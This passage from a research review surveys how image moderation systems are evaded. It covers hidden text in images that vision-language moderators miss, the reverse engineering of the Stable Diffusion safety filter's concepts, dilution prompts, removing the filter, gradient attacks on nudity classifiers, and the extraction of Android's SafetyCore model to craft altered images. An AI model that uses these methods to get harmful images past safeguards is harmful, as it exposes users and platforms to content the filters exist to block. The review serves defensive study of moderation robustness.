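| All nine | 98.6% / 21.6% | 84.5% / 36.5% | 90.4% / 31.1% |

In the first row, GPT-5 passed 99.5% of the generated scenes, mainly because it failed to read the text, which it extracted from only 0.3% of them. In the second row, Gemini extracted 64.2% of the messages and passed 83.7% of the images. These shares add up to 147.9%, so Gemini must have extracted the message from at least 47.9% of the images and still passed them.

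However, the extraction rate counts a response as a success if it contains every character of the message, in any order. A long English transcript will contain the letters of most short words by chance, so the rate may overstate how often a model found the message on a crowded page. This error is less likely with Chinese messages because the script has thousands of characters.

More importantly, the paper reports no test of the same messages in plain print. GPT-5 extracted the text from 58% of the images that resembled everyday objects, yet passed 99% of those images. The disguise may have misled it, or it may not have considered the messages violations. The instructions listed only hate speech, pornography, violence and malicious redirection, and a model could reasonably pass a message outside those categories. The paper therefore does not show how much of GPT-5's 98.6% miss rate on harmful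 images was due to the disguise. This matters less for the generated scenes, because a model cannot judge a message it cannot read.

### Better reading or more suspicion

Li, Ma and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a longer prompt that told the largest Qwen3-VL model to inspect the image for odd textures, transcribe all the text, look for hidden meanings, and then give a verdict. This reduced evasion on the hard-to-read images from 90.4% to 82.7%, but the extraction rate rose by only 2.4 points. For handwriting, the model flagged more images while extracting less text. The prompt warned of hidden risks, so much of the gain probably came from the model flagging images more readily rather than reading them better. False positives rose from 1.5% to 4.2% on a separate set of 1,700 harmless images. Generated scenes still passed 99% of the time because the model could not see the letters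 even with the longer prompt.

The second remedy was fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B on half of the harmful and harmless images and tested it on the other half. Evasion fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, while false positives rose from 1.6% to 8.2%. In a batch of 10,000 images, 100 of them with hidden messages, the fine-tuned model would catch about 87 messages instead of 5 but flag about 810 harmless images instead of 160.

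Again, reading improved much less than detection, with the extraction rate rising from 24.8% to 34.9%. After training, the model flagged 84.6% of the generated scenes but extracted the text from only 9.0%. Li, Ma and colleagues infer that it had mostly learned what such images look like. If so, it might also flag harmless text presented in the same ways, such as a birthday greeting hidden in a forest or a handwritten shopping list. The harmless images came from the open web and were not matched to the nine techniques, so the 8.2% false-positive rate may understate how often the model flags harmless images in those styles.

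When Yang, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on just ten altered Chinese sentences, its detection rate rose from under 60% to over 98% for two kinds of alteration, but false positives rose from 2% to more than 30%. Native speakers who checked the model's answers found that it still did not understand the altered text.

### Tests on newer models

Li, Ma and colleagues also tested 28 models on a tenth of SmuggleBench. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest evasion rate, 82.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 83.2%, was only slightly better than its predecessor. Some techniques had fewer than ten images in this sample, so small differences mean little.

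Vision-language models do better against some other attacks. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) reports that an older attack, AlphaDog, got sexual images past five of six commercial moderation services, but that only one of nine vision-language models, Grok 4.7, failed to detect them.

Vision-language models often miss offensive words drawn as ASCII art. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) showed eight models offensive words drawn as large letters made of smaller characters. Detection averaged 45% when the letters were made of solid blocks and 6% when they were made of pleasant English words. The models labelled the emotion of each image instead of giving a moderation verdict, and a "negative" label counted as detection, so these figures measure whether a model noticed the large word. Shrinking the image usually improved detection because the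 small words blurred and the large one stood out.

In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (October 2026), Peng, Huang and colleagues tested models on 1,076 images from a working moderation system. The images, mostly profile photos, contain web addresses, contact details or slogans in their broad patterns of light and dark, which a person can read by squinting. On a scale where 100 is a perfect transcription, six people scored 98.6, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The far smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.5. The collection consists of cases that had caused trouble for models, so it doesn't measure how common such failures are, but the results show that newer and larger models still fail this way.

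Peng and colleagues then looked for the cause inside Qwen3.5-9B. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations of images detected hidden text almost perfectly but was much worse at identifying the character. Fine texture was a large part of the problem. Blurring it away while keeping the number of image tokens constant raised the model's score from 29.2 to 67.0.

A platform could therefore give the moderator a small copy of each image along with the original. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to 59.0. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) similarly proposes checking several views of an image before judging it. But replacing the original with a smaller copy did not improve GPT-6 Astra's score, which was 8.1 at one-eighth of the original width and height.

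Training worked better. Peng and colleagues gave one copy of Qwen3.5-9B the original image, a smaller version of it and the correct transcription, and trained a second copy to match the first copy's word-by-word predictions from the original image alone. The second copy scored 88.6 on the real images, although its hidden-text training images were synthetic. Unlike the fine-tuned model in SmuggleBench, it could not achieve this score by flagging more images, because it had to write out the text. Training slightly lowered its scores on other tests, from 95.9 to 93.0 for answering questions about documents and from 879 to 833 out of 1,000 on a general reading test.

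## Reverse-engineering the Stable Diffusion safety filter

The safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion v1.4 is simple enough to take apart, unlike a vision-language model, whose rules lie somewhere in billions of weights and can only be inferred from its answers. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to the public in August 2022. The filter compares every finished image with 20 fixed vectors, or lists of numbers. The developers published the filter's code but kept secret the words that the vectors stood for. By October, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, had recovered almost all of those words and found that none of them concerned violence.

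### How the filter works

The filter runs after the model has drawn an image and before the user sees it:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. The filter calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 concept vectors. Each vector is CLIP's embedding of a word or short phrase that describes something the developers wanted to block.
3. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for its concept, the user gets a black image instead.

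The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of *a*. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The thresholds are between 0.18 and 0.22. They seem low because the similarity between a picture and a word is usually far below 1, even when the word fits.

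Three further vectors make the filter stricter, and all three stand for depictions of children. According to the code that Hugging Face distributes in its image-generation library, an image that is close enough to any of the three has 0.01 added to its scores for the 17 main concepts. This has the same effect as lowering the thresholds, so the filter blocks an image if, for any concept *i*,

cos(image, concept i) > threshold i − d

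where *d* is 0.01 for an image that matches one of the three vectors and 0 for any other image. Suppose that an image has a similarity of 0.185 to a concept with a threshold of 0.19. It passes if *d* is 0, but the filter blocks it if *d* is 0.01, because the threshold drops to 0.18. The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix has the two values of *d* the wrong way round, although their main text describes the rule correctly.

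### Recovering the hidden words

The researchers used a dictionary attack on the vectors, a technique for cracking stolen passwords. A website that stores passwords safely keeps only a hash of each one, a scrambled version that cannot be unscrambled. A thief can still hash a long list of likely passwords and look for matches, which works well when the passwords are ordinary words.

Rando and colleagues guessed that the hidden concepts were short English phrases. They learned which version of CLIP the filter used from proposed code changes that the developers never merged. They assembled a dictionary from the 10,000 most common English words, published lists of offensive words and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums, and used CLIP's text encoder to turn each entry into a vector. If that vector had a similarity of 1 to one of the hidden vectors, they had found the concept. The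 search took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar.

CLIP embeddings are easier to attack than password hashes. Changing one letter of a password changes its hash completely, so an attacker can't tell whether a wrong guess was close. CLIP gives similar embeddings to text with similar meanings, so an attacker can use wrong guesses that score a high similarity to choose better ones. The researchers worked out the phrase "explicit content" this way, after each word scored highly on its own.

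They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They also recovered two of the three child-related concepts exactly. After they released the paper, somebody pointed them to a plain list of the concepts in an unlinked repository belonging to LAION, the nonprofit that compiled Stable Diffusion's training data. The list confirmed the matches and supplied the missing phrases. It also showed that the guess that scored 0.93 was less accurate than its score suggested, because it described nudity in general, whereas the real phrase referred to children.

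### Seventeen sexual concepts

All 17 concepts relate to nudity or sex. The filter has no concept for violence, gore or other disturbing content, and Rando and colleagues easily produced violent images while it was running. The stricter treatment of images of children doesn't block such content either, since it only lowers the thresholds for the sexual concepts.

An ordinary black-box test could have shown that violent images pass the filter without any evasion, but it could not have shown whether the violence detector was weak or missing. A developer might fix a weak detector by changing its threshold, but this filter has no violence detector, so no change to its settings would make it detect violence.

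Later tests suggest that the filter also misses a good deal of sexual content. For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) held a public contest to find innocent-sounding prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Professional raters checked about 1,500 of the results, and the filter flagged only 40% of those the raters considered unsafe. The paper's percentages imply about 630 misses, and missing concepts cannot account for all of them. The raters' labels for violence, hate, bias and other non-sexual harms cover at most 388 images. Even if the filter missed all of those, it must have missed roughly 250 others, most of which were probably sexual. The filter would probably catch more than 40% of unsafe images in ordinary use, because the contestants were searching for failures and the generators already had some safety filtering.

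*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human judgements of 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion filter matched the human judgements on 59.0% of the images, and a moderation API matched them on 89.2%.

The filter's narrow coverage also limits research that uses it to measure image safety. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, gave 1,334 risky prompts to three versions of Stable Diffusion and used the filter to count unsafe images. The share it flagged fell from 20.9% for version 1.5 to 14.4% for version 2.1 and 11.3% for the later XL. They also set out to cover violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, but the filter contains only sexual concepts, so its counts can't show whether those other categories improved.

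*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff et al., 2026) found the opposite trend using LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to apply a broader safety policy. Across 17 openly available image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year, and images showing hate or self-harm increased most steeply. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so the choice of classifier may explain only part of the disagreement.

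### Harmless images that it blocks

Rando and colleagues also found that the filter blocked harmless images. It blocked eight of the 15 non-explicit pictures they generated of Donald Trump in swimwear, but none when they asked for the same scene with Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP had placed the pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw". The test is small, but it shows how an association in CLIP's training data can make a filter block harmless images of one person and not another.

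Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, also describes getting a black image when she asked for dolphins. Although she had worked on content moderation, she could only guess that the image was too close to one of the filter's sexual concepts. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that 4,620 of roughly 260,000 images (1.76%) were black. The filter correctly blocked some of these, but others came from harmless terms, including one from computing.

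How often the filter makes this mistake depends on the images. In Quaye and colleagues' data, it flagged about 4% of the pictures that raters considered safe. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), however, rejected the filter because of its high false positive rate.

### Dilution

Rando and colleagues found that sexual images were more likely to pass the filter if the prompt also asked for unrelated details. With one such prompt, explicit images got through about half the time. The method required no knowledge of the hidden concepts. They explain that CLIP produces a single embedding for the whole picture, so the embedding of a busy scene with some nudity is further from that of the word "nudity" than the embedding of a picture of nudity alone.

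A toy model shows why. Represent the unsafe part of an image by a vector *u* of length 1, and *n* harmless objects by vectors h₁ to hₙ, also of length 1. Assume that they are all unrelated, meaning at right angles to one another. The image's embedding is their sum, divided by its length so that the result also has length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of n + 1 such vectors has length √(n + 1), so

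image = (u + h₁ + … + hₙ) / √(n + 1)

If the filter's concept vector is *u* itself, the harmless vectors contribute nothing to the similarity, and

cos(image, u) = 1 / √(n + 1)

Real CLIP similarities are lower, as the thresholds of about 0.2 indicate. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the undiluted image scores 0.30 and that this score shrinks at the same rate.

| Harmless objects added | Similarity in the toy model | Similarity starting from 0.30 |
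|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.19, the filter would block the image if it contained one harmless object but pass it if it contained two, although the unsafe part is the same. The model illustrates the direction of the effect but not its size, because CLIP doesn't simply add up the objects in a picture, and some objects are larger or more closely related than others.

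Gröndahl and colleagues used padding to exploit the same weakness in text classifiers. Padding lowers the score more slowly here than in a classifier that averages word scores, where adding eight neutral words to one abusive word would reduce the score to a ninth instead of a third.

Dilution is a borderline case of evasion because the user changes the prompt rather than the finished picture. But the generator in Stable Diffusion v1.4 does not refuse requests, so the extra details in the prompt defeat only the filter.

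Rando and colleagues suggest dividing each image into its components and checking them separately. In the toy model, a piece that contained only the unsafe part would again have a similarity of 1. But every piece adds another chance of a false positive. If the filter independently flagged each harmless piece 2% of the time, it would block about 17% of harmless images split into nine pieces. The researchers also suggest training CLIP to give explicit content more weight, or checking the prompt as well as the image.

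### The dispute over secrecy

When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit terms. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a description of the filter contributed to a Stable Diffusion model page, natolambert wrote that the concepts were also hidden to make reverse engineering less likely.

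Rando and colleagues accept the first reason as valid but think the disadvantages outweighed it. A company building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion, for example, might reasonably have assumed that a "safety filter" would stop gory pictures. Had the company known that the filter covered only sexual content, it could have added a violence detector. The researchers also warn that developers could use a hidden list for censorship without users noticing. They appeal to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

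The case for secrecy as protection against attackers is weak. The hidden words stayed secret for about two months, cost under a dollar to recover, and were not needed for dilution. Sparing users a list of explicit terms is a better reason, but it did not require hiding what the filter covered. A user who replied to natolambert's description asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity. Saying that the filter detected only nudity and sexual content would have answered the question without printing any explicit terms.

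The researchers do not document an application that caused harm because its builders misunderstood the filter, so the harm from secrecy is plausible but has not been measured. They cite a public request for the original concepts, which the developers answered without mentioning the LAION list. Among other changes, the researchers recommend that developers publish known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones.

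### Deleting the filter

Users need to evade the filter only when somebody else controls it. In the openly released code, the filter is a separate step that runs after the image is complete, so anyone running the program on their own computer can remove it without affecting the generator. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites a tutorial from August 2022, the month of the public release, whose title described removing the filter in five seconds. People who can do this have no reason to learn about dilution, and a more accurate filter would not stop them.

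People also remove the filter for innocent reasons. In the forum thread *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a user describes disabling the filter after it flagged one of the images generated from a request for a toy flying a plane. False positives can therefore lead harmless users to give up whatever protection the filter offers.

When a website generates images for its customers, the filter runs on the website's servers, so customers cannot delete it and have to get their images past it. Studies of evasion are mainly relevant to these services.

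### What later releases and hosts use

Stability AI shifted much of the protection to filtering the training data. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, it used LAION's NSFW filter to remove adult content before training. The filter scores how likely each image is to be unsafe, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* specifies a strict cutoff of 0.1. For version 2.1, Stability AI relaxed the cutoff to 0.98, which removes only images scored as almost certainly unsafe. LAION's filter is based on CLIP, and researchers have since attacked CLIP-based detectors in the laboratory.

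Users can't remove a training-data filter from a finished model, but they can partly reverse its effects by training the model further. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that when users complained about the missing nudity in version 2, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that they could add it back this way. He also said that no critic had explained why a model should include both sexual content and images of children. Some users, however, wanted more protection. In the forum thread *Stable Diffusion v2*, the owner of a Twitter bot that posted generated images wanted to keep the old filter, but saw that it was switched off and could not find instructions for restoring it.

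To measure how much filtering the training data helps, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They then gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 designed to produce unsafe images. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the results were too, and when none were, 16.6% of the results were still unsafe. Removing every training image that any of four classifiers flagged reduced the share only to 13.6%. The researchers attribute the remaining unsafe results largely to the generator's ability to combine things it learned from harmless images.

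Almost all the unsafe results came from the adversarial prompts, since safe prompts produced unsafe results about 1% of the time in every version. After the model originally trained without unsafe images was trained further on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its rate of unsafe results rose by 8.7 percentage points. Someone who fine-tunes a filtered model for a harmless purpose may therefore accidentally weaken its protection.

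Newer releases leave some safety work to developers. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* states that the company filtered the training data but cannot guarantee that it removed all harmful content, and advises developers to add their own safeguards. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* states that the company filters prompts and outputs in its hosted services. According to its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI also compares uploaded images with a database of known child sexual abuse material and gives models extra safety training if testers find harmful capabilities. Its moderators review some unflagged content, so they may notice content that evaded the filters.

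Some hosts let business customers turn the filter off. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, the company always runs a safety checker when people use Stable Diffusion XL or the rival model Flux on its website, but API customers can disable it. Replicate gives false positives as a reason and suggests that these customers use another checker. Stability AI also accepts requests from customers to replace its safeguards with their own. In both cases, how strong the protection is depends on what the customer installs instead.

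Older versions remain harder to control. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway removed an early, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face in August 2024. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Its removal stopped new downloads from that page but did not affect existing copies.

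## Laboratory attacks on nudity and NSFW image classifiers

Dilution gets an image past the Stable Diffusion filter by adding things to the picture. A gradient attack instead changes every pixel very slightly, so the picture looks almost the same. It requires the classifier's weights, which anyone can download for many of the best-known nudity detectors.

### How developers built the classifiers

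Yahoo's open_nsfw, released in 2016, is a small convolutional network that gives each image a single score between 0 and 1. Yahoo published the weights but not the pornographic training images. NudeNet, a free tool from 2019, has a detector that draws boxes around exposed body parts and a classifier that scores the whole image. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifier was trained from scratch on about 160,000 automatically labelled images.

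Many later classifiers start from CLIP and add a small component that makes the decision. LAION's detector adds a four-layer network trained on 240,000 examples. LAION used it to remove 176 million images, about 3% of the total, from its LAION-5B dataset. Q16 instead compares CLIP's embedding of an image with a "positive" and a "negative" vector and chooses the closer one. Its developers started with embeddings of ordinary sentences and adjusted them to separate 2,941 images that people had rated for morality. Q16 therefore detects harms such as violence and degradation, but sexual content is outside its scope. A fifth classifier, MultiHeaded, adds five decision layers to CLIP and was trained on 800 AI-generated images.

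The newest classifiers are vision-language models. LlavaGuard was trained on about 5,500 human-annotated images and gives a written reason with its verdict (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*). Google's equivalent has four billion parameters and is based on the general-purpose model Gemma 3. In *ShieldGemma 2*, Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) describe the pipeline they built to generate deliberately difficult images for training it.

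### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its error. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error. If L is the error, x the image, y its correct label and δ the change, the attacker tries to

maximise L(x + δ, y), with every number in δ between −ε and ε

Qu and colleagues set the limit ε at 0.01 on a scale from 0 for dark to 1 for bright, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. One update is

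new x = x + α × sign(gradient of L)

where α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down.

Take an abstract classifier that sees only two pixels and computes

z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1.4, score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The classifier flags any image that scores above 0.5. An image with pixels of 0.60 and 0.30 has z = 0.10 and a score of 0.525, so the classifier flags it. The first weight is positive and the second negative, so an attacker lowers the score by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. If each pixel can change by at most 0.02, the pixels become 0.58 and 0.32, z falls to −0.04, and the image passes with a score of 0.49. Brightening both pixels by 0.02 would have raised z only to 0.12, because the two effects nearly cancel.

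Because of that cancellation, random noise is much weaker than an attack. If a linear classifier gave all n input numbers weights of equal size, n coordinated changes of size ε would move z by n × ε × the weight, while n random ones would typically move it by only √n × ε × the weight. A typical input of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the attack would move z about 388 times as far as noise of the same size.

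Real networks are nonlinear, so the best direction changes as the image does. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single full-sized step without accounting for this. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming any change that exceeds the limit. DeepFool estimates the smallest change that would alter the classifier's label and applies it step by step.

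### Seven classifiers under attack

For UnsafeBench, presented at a computer security conference in 2025, Qu and colleagues collected 10,146 images and labelled them safe or unsafe themselves. The images came from LAION-5B, a dataset of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated art. The annotators agreed only moderately (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

They tested the five classifiers described above that were available at the time, with the Stable Diffusion filter in place of open_nsfw, along with LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two general vision-language models. They could not attack a third, GPT-4V, because OpenAI does not release its gradients. For each classifier, they drew three samples of 500 images that it had classified correctly, altered them, and measured

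robust accuracy = images still classified correctly / images altered

The attack's success rate is 1 minus robust accuracy. This is not quite an evasion rate, because it could also count harmless images that the attack caused a classifier to flag. The first five columns of figures below are for web images, and the last is for AI-generated ones.

| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average, web images | Average, AI-generated images |
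|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 | 0.290 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 | 0.355 |
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 | 0.357 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 | 0.408 |
| LAION's detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 | 0.444 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 | 0.634 |
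| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 | 0.666 |

The averages overstate the robustness of the five conventional classifiers because one of the four tests is harmless random noise, which accounts for 0.25 of NudeNet's 0.299. Without the noise, NudeNet's average on web images is 0.07, and the best conventional classifier's is 0.34. PGD alone reduced all five to 0.003 or less on both kinds of image. An attacker can choose the strongest method, so the PGD column is the best guide to how these classifiers would perform against someone who has their weights.

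Noise has to be much stronger to have a similar effect. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that NudeNet's average confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.68 under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and to 0.25 at 0.15.

Qu and colleagues attribute the differences to pretraining. NudeNet was trained on 160,000 images, whereas CLIP was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, and the vision-language models combine an image encoder with a large language model. This explanation is plausible, but NudeNet is the only classifier in the comparison trained from scratch, and it also differs from the others in its architecture and data labelling. NudeNet ranked last mostly because of its results under FGSM, the weakest of the three attacks. Under DeepFool, the Stable Diffusion filter did worse than NudeNet despite its CLIP encoder, and under PGD the classifiers did not differ.

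The advantage of the vision-language models is also uncertain, because attacking them is a different task. A vision-language model answers in words, so an attack that only increases its error may produce an irrelevant sentence instead of the opposite verdict. The researchers therefore pushed each model towards a chosen answer, but kept the limit of 100 steps. Shi and colleagues later used up to 2,000 steps and about three times the pixel limit against four vision-language models built for moderation, including LlavaGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision. They succeeded on 70% to 81% of attempts, and on 76% to 86% when they doubled the pixel limit. Their attack made the models flag harmless images, so these figures are not evasion rates, but they show that the verdicts of such models are far from stable.

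Qu and colleagues' own remedy is PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA that they fine-tuned on 80% of their dataset. Its average robust accuracy was 0.952 on the remaining images and 0.912 on a separate set of AI-generated ones. This is a surprisingly large improvement over the original LLaVA, given that the training included no adversarial images. Shi and colleagues' longer attack would be a good test of whether the improvement lasts.

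### Why generated images are easier to attack

Every classifier except InstructBLIP had lower average robust accuracy on AI-generated images. The classifiers were generally less confident about these images even before the attack, so their scores were closer to the threshold and a smaller change was enough to alter the classification. The same amount of perturbation also increased the classifiers' error more on them.

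Qu and colleagues trace this to differences between generated images and the web images used to train most of the classifiers. In the sexual category, the Stable Diffusion filter's F1 fell from 0.833 on web images to 0.727 on generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. The missed images often showed nudity in an artistic style or a grid of small pictures. To check that these features were responsible, they turned unsafe web images that the classifiers had caught into oil paintings or grids, discarding versions whose content had changed. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer.

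However, unfamiliarity with AI-generated images can't fully explain the weaker robustness. MultiHeaded was trained only on such images and recognised sexual content better in them than in web images, yet its robust accuracy fell the most, from 0.507 to 0.408.

### A sturdier version of CLIP

If the weakness lies in CLIP's embeddings, one repair is to retrain CLIP so that small changes to an image barely move its embedding. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this on NSFW detection. Their main method trains a new encoder φ to minimise

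max over δ of ‖original φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

For each training image, the method searches for the small change that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered image. It then adjusts the new encoder's weights to reduce that distance. Training uses ordinary, unlabeled photographs. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, developers can substitute the new encoder in systems built for CLIP.

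The researchers' detector compares a new image's embedding with those of labelled reference images, 500 per class, and copies the label of the most similar one. It has no trained decision layer. To attack it, they altered each image to bring its embedding closer to those of 16 images from the opposite class. The attack used the encoder's gradients but not the reference pool, which a platform could keep private. They attacked LAION's detector the same way, using CLIP's gradients but not the decision network on top. The table gives the percentage of images that each detector classified correctly.

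| Detector | Harmless, unaltered | Sexual, unaltered | Harmless, attacked | Sexual, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
| Reference images with ordinary CLIP | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Reference images with robust CLIP | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| LAION's detector and robust CLIP together | 89.6 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 91.0 |

The attack made ordinary CLIP miss about 96% of the sexual images it had originally caught, and robust CLIP miss 16%. In a stricter test with a third class for suggestive pictures, robust CLIP still labelled 75.0% of the attacked images as pornographic, while ordinary CLIP labelled only 4.2% that way. With full access to LAION's detector, including its decision network, the attack reduced the detector's accuracy to 0% on both sexual and harmless images.

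The combined detector in the last row flags an image if either part does. Its 91.0% is a cautious estimate for this kind of attack, because the researchers allowed a separate alteration against each part, whereas a real attacker would need one alteration that fooled both. But an attacker with all of LAION's weights could defeat the LAION part, leaving only the robust part.

Robustness reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. Robust CLIP correctly classified 92.2% of harmless images, compared with 95.4% for ordinary CLIP and 89.6% for the combined detector. In a batch of 10,000 images of which 3% are sexual, LAION's detector alone would wrongly flag about 175 harmless images and the combination about 1,000, though both would catch practically all of the 300 sexual ones. Croce and colleagues consider this acceptable for cleaning a training dataset, where losing a photograph does little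 harm, but a social network would probably find that rate too high for blocking its users' photographs.

The retraining method also affects accuracy on unaltered images. Another version of robust CLIP, trained with image labels, recognised only 79.0% of unaltered pornographic images in the three-class test, and only 32.2% with a different encoder design. The researchers suggest that training with labels makes CLIP perform worse on images unlike those in the training set.

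This experiment was a weaker test than a full white-box attack. An attacker who obtained the reference images could target them directly and might do better against robust CLIP. Croce and colleagues also changed each colour value by at most about 3%, so the experiment did not test larger, visible changes such as recolouring.

### From one detector to another

Most attackers do not have the weights of the classifier they want to fool, so it matters whether an image altered for one detector also fools others. Shi and colleagues tried their altered images on the three models they had not attacked. The success rate fell from at least 76% to between 0.7% and 3.7%, which they attribute to the models' different image encoders. However, they did not try to make the attack transfer. They imagined an attacker who runs a competing service and wants to disrupt a rival's service without causing false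 alarms on their own.

Attacks may transfer more easily between detectors that share a type of encoder. *RAID* (2025) examined a related kind of classifier, which detects AI-generated images. Alterations designed for one CLIP-based detector fooled other CLIP-based detectors at least 77.6% of the time, while those designed for a detector that examines small patches fooled other detectors at most 18.5% of the time.

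The attack on LAION's NSFW detector used only the public encoder, yet 72% of the sexual images passed. This is further evidence that a company gets limited protection from training its own decision layer and keeping it secret if it builds on a public version of CLIP.

### Detectors on phones

Running a detector on a phone keeps private pictures off a company's servers, but it also gives the phone's owner access to the model. Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity and other sensitive content, in November 2024. When SafetyCore flags a picture in Google Messages, the app blurs it and shows a warning.

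Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, extracted the model from a Pixel phone. The file stored the weights in a compressed form that does not allow gradient calculations, so they reconstructed close approximations of the weights and ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on this copy. They then sent three altered, harmless pictures to an Android phone, and Google Messages blurred all three, which confirms that an alteration computed on the copy also works in the real app.

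The researchers write that the same method can stop the app from blurring an explicit picture, but they did not illustrate this for ethical reasons. The claim is credible because the same mathematics applies to causing false alarms and avoiding detection, but they give no success rate for either. They work for Skyld, a security company, and their three false alarms are not enough to support their conclusion that attackers can "fully bypass" the filter. They also prepared the pictures at the exact size the model expects, and compression could remove part of an alteration when a picture is sent to another phone. In Shi and colleagues' tests on Llama Guard 3 Vision, compression reduced an attack's success rate only from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing the image reduced it to 61.4%.

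Because Android phones share the same model, an attacker needs to extract it only once. Google can replace the model, and old alterations may then fail, but an attacker could extract the new model and develop new ones. Encrypting the file would slow attackers down but not stop them, because the phone has to decrypt the model to run it.

### Disagreement between detectors

Researchers also use these classifiers for measurement, for example to count how many unsafe images a generator produces. The results depend heavily on which classifier they use. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write innocent-looking prompts that might cause image generators to produce harmful pictures, then ran three classifiers on the results. The "attacks" in this study are prompts, not changes to pixels. The table shows the share of images that each classifier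 flagged.

| Source of the prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 15% | 18% |
| Language models given an example | 40% | 3% | 17% |
| Language models given a strategy | 51% | 2% | 12% |
| Language models given both | 31% | 36% | 12% |

Q16 is designed to detect different harms, which may explain why its figures differ. But NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter are both designed to detect nudity, and in the third row one flagged 51% of the images and the other 2%. In the last row, the filter flagged more than NudeNet. Quaye and colleagues attribute the pattern to the prompts, arguing that a strategy alone produces narrow attacks and that their combined method is more consistent. This is hard to accept because the filter's concepts are all sexual, yet in the last condition it flagged 41% of the images from prompts based on social bias and 40%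 of those from prompts based on sexual content. The researchers measured the safety of the new images only with classifiers, so there are no human labels to show which classifier was wrong.

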